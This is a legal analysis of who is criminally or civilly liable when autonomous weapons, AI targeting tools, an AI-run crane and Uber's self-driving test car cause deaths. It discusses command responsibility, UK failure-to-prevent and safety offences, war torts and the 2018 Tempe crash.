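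### What the test report would tell her

The colonel's knowledge matters once there has been a warning, or if a future rule makes the drone a subordinate. As a military commander, she faces the "should have known" test. Buchan and Tsagourias would not accept the excuse that she does not understand the technology. They expect a commander to learn what her weapons can and cannot do, and to install an available upgrade that better distinguishes civilian from military targets, though she does not have to check every line of code.

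Test data would show the commander the drone's error rate. If the drone had mistaken one crowded building in fifty for a weapons store, she would know that a wrongful strike was likely at some point, though not where or when. That knowledge would probably oblige her to ask more questions before sending the drone into a city, as information about violent soldiers would in the Čelebići judges' example.

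Good test results would help her only up to a point. Bo warns that an accuracy rate comes from a sample and may not show how a system will behave in new circumstances. A drone tested over empty desert might perform very differently above apartment blocks. The colonel should at least ask where the tests took place and what the drone had to tell apart.

Earlier errors in training or combat are stronger evidence, as are technical reports of a defect or even press reports. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act gives notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same model. Notice should usually cover the whole model, because drones running the same program share its faults, whereas one soldier's crime is weak evidence about other soldiers. It is less clear that an error of one type gives notice of another, since a drone that mistakes shelters for depots might not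 also misjudge how many bystanders a lawful strike would kill.

The shelter strike would put both the superior and the operator on notice, Spadaro writes, and the superior might have to ground the system until someone fixes it. A successor to the colonel would probably not be liable for failing to deal with that first strike, since international courts have refused to hold new commanders responsible for crimes committed before they took charge. But a successor who learned of the fault and sent up the same drone could be liable for any deaths that followed.

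Human Rights Watch, applying the Čelebići test, fears that a robot could commit repeated criminal acts before any human had a duty to stop it. If Article 28 requires commanders to go looking for information, that duty would arise sooner, but still not immediately, because some faults show up only in combat.

The colonel might also have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Buchan and Tsagourias think the "should have known" test requires commanders to scrutinise what a weapon reports, so sincere but careless trust would be no defence. If the drone had sent her the shelter's image and a proposed time of attack, and she had ignored them, a court could probably infer that she knew or should have known. It could not infer this if the report had arrived a fraction of a second before the missile, or in a form nobody could read.

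### What she could have done about it

The last element is a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures. For an autonomous weapon, most of the useful measures come before launch. The colonel could restrict the drone to an area without civilians, shorten its search, load a list of protected sites, or require a supervisor who can abort. Spadaro adds that operators could be trained to recognise a malfunction and shut the system down. If a cyber weapon is loose in an enemy's closed network, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the commander might have to warn the enemy.

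Once the drone is in the air, the commander may have no time to intervene. A court following the Bemba appeal could not blame her for failing to do what she had no power to do, but it could ask why she released the drone without a way to stop it. That question is mainly about her own order, so her direct liability matters more than her responsibility as a superior.

### Charging the people who launched it

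Direct liability does not depend on whether a drone can be a subordinate. If the colonel or the sergeant had used the drone to kill the families, they would be guilty of a war crime, and the drone would be a weapon like any other. They would also be guilty if they had known that it would hit the shelter in the ordinary course of events.

A commander would be hard to convict at the ICC, whose appeals judges require the accused to have foreseen the result as a virtual certainty. A one-in-fifty chance of error on each building falls far short of that. Recklessness would fit much better, but Buchan and Tsagourias read the ICC's case law as excluding it, while Scharf and Bazzy cite scholarship that finds some room for it in the statute. Additional Protocol I prohibits "wilfully" attacking civilians, which includes recklessness according to the Red Cross commentary. A national court that used the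 protocol's standard might therefore convict someone whom the ICC would acquit.

The table gives the likely results for four versions of the strike. The last column assumes a future rule that treats the drone as a subordinate and its wrongful act as the underlying crime.

| Before the launch | Sergeant, directly liable | Colonel, as his superior under present law | Colonel, if the drone counted as a subordinate |
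|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests found no problem | No | No | No, because she had no warning |
| A test report warned of confusion between shelters and depots, and nobody read it | Probably not | Probably not, because he committed no crime | Probably, if she had effective control |
| The drone hit a clinic last week, and both of them knew it still had the fault | Possibly, if recklessness is enough | Possibly, if his launch was a crime | Probably, if she had effective control |
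| He knew that the drone would hit the shelter | Yes | Yes, if she should have known and did too little | Yes, on the same conditions |

A new rule would matter most in the second case, where the colonel was merely careless, and Spadaro opposes one for that reason. She thinks it would introduce a standard of criminal negligence that made anyone "in putative control" liable as a superior. She also thinks it would widen the existing mismatch between how much superiors are to blame and what courts convict them of. She would rather ensure that a human keeps enough control over each weapon to be directly responsible for what it does. That person's superiors could then be liable in the usual way.

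Bo expects criminal law to move towards punishing people for failing to supervise and for taking foreseeable risks. She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. In aviation, responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. In the shelter case, the sergeant is the obvious person to blame, but he did not choose the drone or the district.

### Twenty seconds per target

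The best-known military AI systems, Lavender and Gospel, recommend targets but do not fire. Israel's military has used both in Gaza. Gospel mainly identifies buildings and other structures, while Lavender scores individual Palestinians from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble known militants, based on data such as their contacts and how often they change phones. +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose reporting Scharf and Bazzy summarise, reported that Lavender at first marked as many as 37,000 men as possible militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases.

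A person still had to approve each strike. But one source told +972 that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was male. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and has described its systems as tools for analysts.

If the reporting is accurate, the analysts and officers who approve the strikes are human subordinates whose superiors set the procedures, so these cases do not depend on the idea of a digital subordinate. Prosecutors would have to prove that an analyst committed a crime, which is difficult if the analyst honestly believed the machine's output. Scharf and Bazzy suggest that the analyst's guilt may depend on whether relying on the system was a reasonable mistake, given its known limitations.

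The officers who set up the procedure might be in a worse legal position than the analysts. With an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 names would wrongly mark about 3,700 people. An analyst looking at one name could think it was probably correct, but an officer who ordered attacks on the whole list with only a token check could be practically certain that some of the people on it were civilians. The law is unsettled on whether a court may add up the risk this way or must consider each strike separately.

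When an AI helps find a target, it is sometimes still fairly clear who decided to attack. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool that analysed intercepted calls to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. The New York Times reported that the resulting strike killed him and more than 125 civilians. According to press accounts, officers approved it despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The AI supplied a location, and humans decided that the expected deaths were acceptable. A court could examine that decision much as it would if an informant had supplied the address. Scharf and Bazzy, however, think the case illustrates how AI complicates accountability.

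Scharf and Bazzy also propose convicting commanders, developers and others as accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him of knowingly contributing to crimes that others carried out. The comparison is strained because the provision used to convict him covers contributions to a crime by a group of persons acting with a common purpose. Katanga helped people who meant to commit crimes, whereas a developer whose software mistakes a shelter for a depot has contributed to an accident. Scharf and Bazzy would also convict people who only "should have known" what they were enabling, a much lower standard than the knowledge required in Katanga's case.

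### Is the gap any wider than in human warfare?

Human Rights Watch concludes that autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap large enough to justify banning them. When a soldier commits a war crime that his commander could not have foreseen, the soldier is still liable, but if a robot commits the same unforeseeable act, nobody is liable.

Kevin Jon Heller disagrees in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). War already causes many accidental civilian deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible, such as when a normally reliable missile malfunctions or a soldier attacks a vehicle he mistakes for an enemy tank. Heller thinks autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen this gap in responsibility, and he expects them to narrow it because they should identify targets more accurately than people do.

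Heller is right about the shelter strike. A pilot who bombed the same building on the same faulty information, honestly believing it to be a weapons store, would not be guilty of a war crime either. The machine's error is therefore closer to a soldier's mistake than to the soldier's crime that Human Rights Watch compares it with.

Bo replied in 2025 that nobody can make the comparison properly. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and states have not agreed on what error rate to tolerate from a machine. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate, because people choose the training data and decide which behaviour looks suspicious, and the machine's output then shapes what other people do. Bo also does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable. She quotes work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears in ordinary air strikes, where the person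 who prepares the target can blame pressure from the commander and the commander can blame the intelligence.

Her reply weakens Heller's prediction more than his basic point. Even if autonomous weapons are more accurate, the number of strikes matters as well as the error rate. Gospel reportedly raised the number of targets produced from tens a year to hundreds a day. A system that made half as many errors per strike but carried out ten times as many strikes would cause five times as many mistaken attacks, and each could be an accident for which nobody is liable. Heller responded to Bo and two other critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the last article in the journal's symposium on his work.

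### Making the state pay

Victims could be compensated without a conviction. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed an international system of "war torts", first in a 2016 article on autonomous weapons and then more broadly in 2022. (A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation.) States already owe reparations for violating the laws of war, but international law gives individual civilians no remedy, and nobody has to pay for unintended, lawful harm. Under Crootof's 2022 proposal, states would pay for the harm they cause civilians in armed conflict, whether or not they broke the law.

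The families from the shelter would benefit considerably, because they would only need to prove that the state's drone caused their losses, not what the colonel knew or what counts as a subordinate. The state would also have a financial reason to test its weapons and restrict where they operate.

At present the families would probably get nothing from a court. Human Rights Watch examined US law, which it considers unusually friendly to people who sue, and found the military almost completely protected. The government is immune from claims over policy choices, wartime combat and events in foreign countries. When the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the immunity for combat barred the victims' heirs from suing the United States, and the maker of the ship's air-defence system was immune too. Families can sometimes sue a weapon's manufacturer, but usually not if the government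 approved precise specifications and the company followed them without hiding a known danger.

Human Rights Watch does not think no-fault compensation would close the gap, because victims are also entitled to see the guilty punished and future harm deterred. It is right about punishment but too pessimistic about deterrence. An army that has to pay for every civilian its drones kill has a reason to kill fewer, although a rich state at war might treat the payments as a cost of fighting. A greater obstacle is that the states with the most advanced weapons would have to agree to pay.

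Strict criminal liability would send people to prison without proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy reject it, in reply to Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, who argued in 2025 that taking part in a system such as an AI-assisted military operation should be enough for a conviction, whatever the person intended. Williams and Westlake relied on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal that holds members of a joint criminal plan liable for further crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy point out that those further crimes must have been foreseeable, so the doctrine does require some fault. The Rome Statute does not include the doctrine, and the tribunal that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia found that it was not part of customary law in 1975.

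They also object, on practical grounds, that strict criminal liability would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute. States are reluctant to accept new limits, and some experts fear that reopening the laws of war would weaken them. War torts would avoid the objection to punishing people without fault, but states would still have to agree to them.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2019 its Group of Governmental Experts affirmed a set of guiding principles, two of which are directly relevant to the colonel's case. One is that accountability should be ensured, including by keeping these weapons "within a responsible chain of command and control". The other is that the weapons should not be treated as if they were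 human. These principles fit Spadaro's position better than the idea of a digital subordinate, because they keep responsibility with people and treat the weapon as a machine. But they do not specify who is criminally liable when a weapon hits the wrong building.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the United States and Russia were among the major military powers opposed to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pressed for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

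The conference instead gave the expert group a mandate to write an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is finished. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

The expert group still has to draft the substantive provisions. Those provisions would settle the colonel's case only if they specified who answers for each launch and whether carelessness is enough to convict that person. Even then, they might be voluntary, in which case they could not by themselves make anyone criminally liable.

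## Company officers and the crime of failing to prevent

The colonel in the drone example would probably escape superior responsibility because neither the sergeant nor the drone committed a crime. Domestic laws on companies also punish people in charge for what they failed to prevent. Some of these laws require an underlying crime too, but others apply to a dangerous situation whatever caused it.

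### Rats in the Baltimore warehouse

John Park was president and chief executive of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. He worked in Philadelphia and delegated what a colleague called "normal operating duties", including sanitation. Chief Justice Burger (1975) recounted the facts in *United States v. Park*. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces federal food safety law, wrote to Park about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found rat and mouse droppings, gaps under the doors and a hole that rodents had chewed in a bale of lime Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents and some contaminated food.

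Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five counts of exposing food to contamination. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park did not. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the January letter, Acme's head of legal affairs told him that the vice president in Baltimore was already investigating, and Park did not think he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination, he accepted that he was responsible for sanitation throughout the company and that its sanitation system "wasn't working perfectly". Apart from the Baltimore vice president, the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities.

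The jury convicted Park on all five counts, and he was fined $50 for each. An appeals court reversed the conviction because the judge's instructions might have let jurors convict him without finding that he had done anything wrong. In 1975 the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by six votes to three.

Burger relied on *Dotterweich*, a 1943 case about the president of a company that shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. The Court held in that case that federal food and drug law did not require "awareness of some wrongdoing" and could apply to anyone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Burger explained in Park's case that, to establish this relation, prosecutors have to prove more than that the defendant was president. They have to prove that the defendant's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and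 that the defendant failed to do so.

A defendant can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation, because the law does not "require that which is objectively impossible". They must produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had the power. Park never asked the judge to instruct the jury on this defence. Burger doubted that it would have helped him, because even if no chief executive could control daily conditions in 874 shops, Park might still have been able to keep 16 warehouses free of obvious filth.

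Delegation did not protect Park either, because he continued to rely on his subordinates to keep the warehouses clean after the 1970 letter had put him on notice that he could not rely on them.

This duty is much stricter than the one international judges have imposed on military commanders. In Čelebići, the judges refused to punish a superior merely for failing to find out about subordinates' crimes. Burger held that managers in the food business must "seek out and remedy violations" and, above all, take measures to prevent them. The stricter duty is easier to accept because the possible penalties are lighter. Park paid $250, while a commander can spend many years in prison.

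Park's case is a better model for AI than any of the war crimes cases because rats, rather than people, contaminated the food. Prosecutors did not need to find an employee with a guilty mind, only a forbidden condition and a person with the authority to correct it. A legislature could write a similar offence for unsafe autonomous machinery. It would have to do so before prosecutors could take this approach, because *Park* interprets a statute from which Congress had already removed the usual mental element. The decision does not allow prosecutors to charge every executive whose machine hurts someone.

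### Three British offences

British failure-to-prevent offences address the difficulty of holding large companies responsible for crimes by junior staff. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* summarises the older rule, under which a company was guilty of an offence only if a person representing its "directing mind and will" had committed it. In a large company that usually meant a few directors. If a junior salesperson paid a bribe and the directors knew nothing about it, the company was not guilty.

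Parliament responded with failure-to-prevent offences, which cover certain crimes by an associated person. An associated person is someone who performs services for the organisation, and can be an employee, an agent or another company, such as a subsidiary. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), an options paper for the government, compares the first two offences in detail. Parliament added the third in 2023.

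| Offence | Underlying crime | Link to the organisation | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent bribery (Bribery Act 2010) | An associated person bribes someone | The briber meant to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the organisation | Adequate procedures |
| Failure to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion (Criminal Finances Act 2017) | An associated person helps someone else evade tax | The helper was acting as an associated person | Reasonable procedures, or good reason to have none |
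| Failure to prevent fraud (2023 Act, in force since September 2025) | An associated person commits fraud | The fraudster meant to benefit the organisation or its client | Reasonable procedures, or good reason to have none |

For example, a salesperson on commission might lie to customers to win orders. The salesperson wants the commission, but because it depends on the company's sales, they also intend the company to benefit. If prosecutors prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt, the company is guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The salesperson need not have been convicted. The offence of failing to prevent fraud applies only to large organisations.

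The phrase "adequate procedures" is awkward because any procedures that come before a court have already failed to stop a bribe, and a judge could call them inadequate for that reason alone. A House of Lords committee thought it very unlikely that judges would read the phrase so strictly, but the Law Commission preferred "reasonable" for any new offence. Under official guidance on bribery and tax evasion, organisations should assess their risks, check the people they deal with, train their staff, and monitor their procedures. The procedures should be proportionate, and senior managers should be committed to them.

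The Law Commission asked in 2021 whether Parliament should create more offences of this kind. A narrow majority of respondents said no, although the main prosecuting agencies were in favour. In 2022 the Commission gave the government four options, covering fraud, human rights abuses, the neglect or ill-treatment of vulnerable people, and computer misuse. It rejected a general offence of failing to prevent crime, because organisations would have had to look for every way anyone connected with them might offend.

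### An agent that commits no crime

Suppose Parliament copied these offences and made it a crime to fail to prevent an associated person from unlawfully killing someone. The port whose AI agent lowered a container onto a dock worker would still not be guilty, because the agent is not a person and cannot commit the underlying crime.

The fraud offence already has this weakness. In the Law Commission's example of an AI system that sends false statements to investors, no employee knows about the statements, so no associated person has committed fraud. The company would therefore fall outside the offence, even though Parliament designed the offence for companies whose directors know nothing about the crime. Prosecutors have one narrow route, because an associated person can also be a company, although the Commission's 2025 paper on AI describes this type of liability as arising "where an associated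 natural person commits the offence". If the port had hired a firm to run the crane agent, the port could be guilty of failing to prevent a crime by that firm, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the firm had committed one.

Another obstacle is that the Law Commission thought most failure-to-prevent offences should require an intention to benefit the organisation, partly to protect companies whose own staff defraud them. A court would not recognise a crane agent as intending anything. Still, the reason for the requirement fits AI agents better than its wording does. The Commission thought the case for making organisations prevent crime was strongest where their targets and bonuses encourage crime. A port that trains its agent to move as many containers an hour as possible has created much the same pressure.

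Parliament could avoid these problems by treating an AI agent's conduct as a crime if the same conduct by a human would be one. It has already used a milder legal fiction for bribery abroad, where an organisation can be guilty of failing to prevent the bribery even if the briber is beyond the reach of UK law. Campaigners proposed a similar offence for human rights abuses, covering acts overseas that would be crimes if committed in England.

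But these fictions only move the act to another country, and a court can still examine the state of mind of the person who did it. With the crane, the court would have to invent the state of mind as well. If a human driver had lowered the container, the death might have been murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on what the driver knew and intended. A jury could not tell from the agent's behaviour which of these to imagine. Parliament could avoid the problem by dropping the mental element, but the result would be an offence of letting a machine endanger people without taking reasonable precautions, and British law already has an offence very like that.

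### Duties to control the risk itself

The Law Commission wrote in 2022 that health and safety law was unlikely to need failure-to-prevent offences, because prosecutors can already charge companies directly. The main statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, makes it a crime for employers to break their duties to ensure the safety of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable" and to run their business so that it does not expose other people to risk.

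A conviction does not require that anyone was hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London over legionella bacteria in its cooling system. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any passer-by had inhaled the bacteria, because the possibility of danger was enough. As in Park's case, the danger did not come from a person, and this made no difference to liability.

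Prosecutors of the port would first have to prove that the crane exposed workers to a real danger. The four near misses in its log might be enough, even if the fifth container had landed safely. The port would then have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the cost, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The port would have to explain why it did not fence the yard, slow the crane at night, fit sensors that stop it when a person is underneath, or have someone read the log.

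Prosecutors would not have to explain why the agent lowered the container. In 2008 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld convictions after a dumper truck overturned and killed its driver, although prosecutors had not established exactly how the accident happened. This helps prosecutors considerably in cases involving AI systems, because even the developers often cannot explain why a system produced a particular output.

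These duties would also protect the visiting lorry driver, whose family might struggle to win compensation because the port did not employ him. A court could convict the port of exposing him to risk, based on much the same evidence as in the dock worker's case.

If the port's offence is attributable to the neglect of a director or manager, that person is also guilty of it and can go to prison for up to two years. "Manager" has a narrow meaning here. The Law Commission cites a case in which a court held that a bookshop's deputy manager did not qualify because he did not help to govern the company. The person who never opened the crane's log would therefore escape this form of liability if they ran only a small part of the port. Like the technician, they could still be prosecuted for breaching an employee's duty to take reasonable care for other people's safety.

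Corporate manslaughter is a more serious charge that also does not depend on an individual's crime. Under a 2007 Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care. "Gross" is a demanding standard. Parliament used the same test in a 2015 offence for care providers whose staff mistreat patients, and as far as the Law Commission knew in 2022, nobody had yet prosecuted a provider for that offence. The Commission called the required degree of fault surprisingly high and suggested this might be why.

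The Commission also concluded that a company should be able to commit an offence of negligence even if no individual was negligent. It borrowed an example from the Canadian government in which three employees each turn off one of a factory's three safety systems, believing that the other two will be enough. Each employee alone might not be guilty of manslaughter, but together they have left the factory unprotected, and Canadian law lets a court add their actions together. Something similar could easily happen at the port if one team increased the crane's speed, another gave the technician more screens to watch, and a third turned off a sensor that kept raising false alarms.

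Health and safety law fits the crane case well because the port is an employer running a business. A family that buys a household robot is not an employer or a business, so these duties would not apply to the family if the robot injured a visitor. A conviction would also record only that the port exposed people to risk, which the dead worker's relatives may think understates what happened.

### Reform since 2022

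The Law Commission made no proposals in its 2025 paper. It said that autonomous systems may create liability gaps but will not necessarily do so, and that gaps are most likely where a system is hardest to predict and control. It cited the legal scholar Mark Dsouza, who thinks existing criminal law can cope with AI at least in the medium term. It said that a future project might consider civil or criminal liability for what AI systems do or fail to do.

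No law reform project on criminal liability for AI has begun. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) included projects on product liability and on automated decisions by public bodies, but none on this subject. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement also excludes criminal law, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*.

The product liability project has moved fastest. In October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on treating AI systems as products even when customers download them. The Commission's *Product liability* page also proposes that courts should sometimes presume a defect if the evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, leaving the defendant to disprove it. This would help the dock worker's family sue the crane agent's developer, but it would not make anyone guilty of a crime. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in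 late 2027.

Parliament has made companies easier to convict. According to Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), an organisation commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their authority. The rule took effect on 29 June 2026, and an earlier version covered only economic crimes. It would apply if a senior manager at the port committed manslaughter by knowingly running a lethal crane, but not if the agent alone made the decision.

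### Blame and paperwork

Three judges dissented in Park's case, and their objection applies to any law that punishes people for holding a position of responsibility. Justice Stewart complained that the trial judge had told jurors to convict Park if he was "responsible" without saying what that meant, which he thought amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. Stewart accepted the majority's account of the law, which he called "the language of negligence", but thought a jury had to find negligence before it could convict. Park's fine was small, but a first offence carried up to a year in prison and a second up to three years.

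Burger replied that the duty was demanding, and perhaps onerous, but that people who choose to run businesses affecting public health should expect it. He also said that the test involves "some measure of blameworthiness". That is a fair description of Park's case, since he had received a warning and was probably negligent, but it is less convincing for an executive who has had no warning and has taken sensible precautions. The defence of powerlessness would not help such an executive, because a chief executive could nearly always have done more.

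A defence of reasonable precautions is fairer because careful people can use it. The British offences include one, although the company has to prove it. The Law Commission defended this arrangement partly because prosecutors must first prove the underlying crime. An offence written for AI agents would have no underlying crime, so this argument would not apply. The Commission also argued that a company knows its own procedures better than prosecutors do and cannot be imprisoned, and those arguments would still apply. Health and safety law has long required employers to prove that they did what was reasonably practicable, and the House of Lords accepted this in 2008.

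The Law Commission was more worried about convicting individual directors for neglect, which can attach a serious stigma to fairly ordinary carelessness and may discourage people from becoming directors. It concluded that neglect should be enough to convict a director only when the company's own offence is one of negligence or strict liability. Health and safety offences meet that condition, so a port director convicted for ignoring the crane would have little ground for complaint.

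Companies have a more practical objection: these offences add a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. GC100, which represents senior lawyers at large listed companies, predicted that a new failure-to-prevent offence would "add cost but little value", because companies would reassess controls they already had. The Crown Prosecution Service thought companies would have to do little more than they were already legally expected to do, and that prosecutors could more easily punish those that fell short. Neither response addresses companies that write good policies but don't follow them.

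That company would find it harder to use its written policy as a defence if the danger came from a machine. A crane's log can show how often an alarm sounded and how long the technician took to press the stop button, and prosecutors can compare this with the written procedure. A port that kept no log would prevent this comparison, but it would probably be unable to prove that it took every reasonably practicable precaution, as health and safety law requires.

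## The Uber test car death and the conviction of its backup driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. To take over if the software failed, Uber had put an employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, who is the only person convicted over the death. The company banned its operators from using phones and had cameras that could show whether they obeyed, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

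The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

### The last six seconds

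Uber had added its own sensors and software to the car, a Volvo XC90. It was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
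|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary at first, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary at first, then travelling along the next lane |
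| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the software began a gradual slowdown |

The software used an object's type and previous positions to predict where it would go, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore lost the record of her walking towards the car's lane. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

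The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had built in a one-second delay, called "action suppression", before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator got no warning during that second. After the delay, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision without exceeding a set limit on how hard it could brake. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, although braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

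Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no activity.

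The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and prevent the crash. The road looked dark in the car's video, but investigators who visited at the same time of night found that the street lights lit it well enough. Herzberg had crossed where signs told pedestrians not to, and she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgment.

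### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's software switched that system off whenever it took over the driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But after the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority, which suggests that Uber could have kept Volvo's system on before the crash.

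Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one in autumn 2017. Before then, one operator watched the road while the other recorded what the software did. Afterward, the driver did both jobs, recording events on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second operator could have spotted Herzberg, and would also have made it much harder for Vasquez to watch television.

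With only one operator in the car, the cameras were the main way to check that someone was watching the road. Uber told the NTSB that managers reviewed the recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

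Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in it. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with operators' complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also criticised Arizona for not vetting companies before they tested on public roads.

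### Who answered for the death

The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, sent it back with a one-page letter. Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of the video to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

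Polk cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company. She decided only whether to charge the corporation, and her letter does not discuss whether any of its managers had committed a crime.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court can reclassify as a misdemeanour if the defendant completes probation. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death, so the conviction does not establish how much Vasquez was to blame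 for Herzberg's death.

The plea also meant that no jury decided what the law requires of a backup driver. Arizona bans people from watching video while they are "driving", but Vasquez could have argued that the software was driving. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies the car as Level 3, which means the person in the seat is not driving while the system is on. The NTSB thought Uber was aiming for Level 4. Vasquez had agreed to watch the road continuously, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and neither level describes that role.

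Uber settled the civil claim by Herzberg's family soon after the crash. The family had a strong position because Vasquez was an employee, so under vicarious liability Uber would probably have had to pay for her carelessness even if its software and management had been faultless. Watching television broke the company's rules, but employers are usually still liable for employees who do their work badly. If the driver's seat had been empty, the family would have had to prove that Uber itself was negligent or that the car was defective.

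A backup operator therefore makes it easier for victims to get compensation from the deployer. Victims can also sue the operator, who probably has too little money to be worth suing. An employer can pay the damages its employee owes, but the employee must serve any criminal sentence personally. Vasquez faced a criminal case for almost three years, while Uber's risk of prosecution had ended in March 2019.

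### What Uber's managers knew

Superior responsibility covers only international crimes, so it could not have applied to Uber's managers. Its test is still useful for examining their conduct, and this time there is an underlying crime, because Vasquez admitted to one.

Uber's managers also had effective control over Vasquez and the car. They could retrain or dismiss operators, watch recordings of them and keep the cars off the road. The day after the crash, Uber stopped all its testing on public roads.

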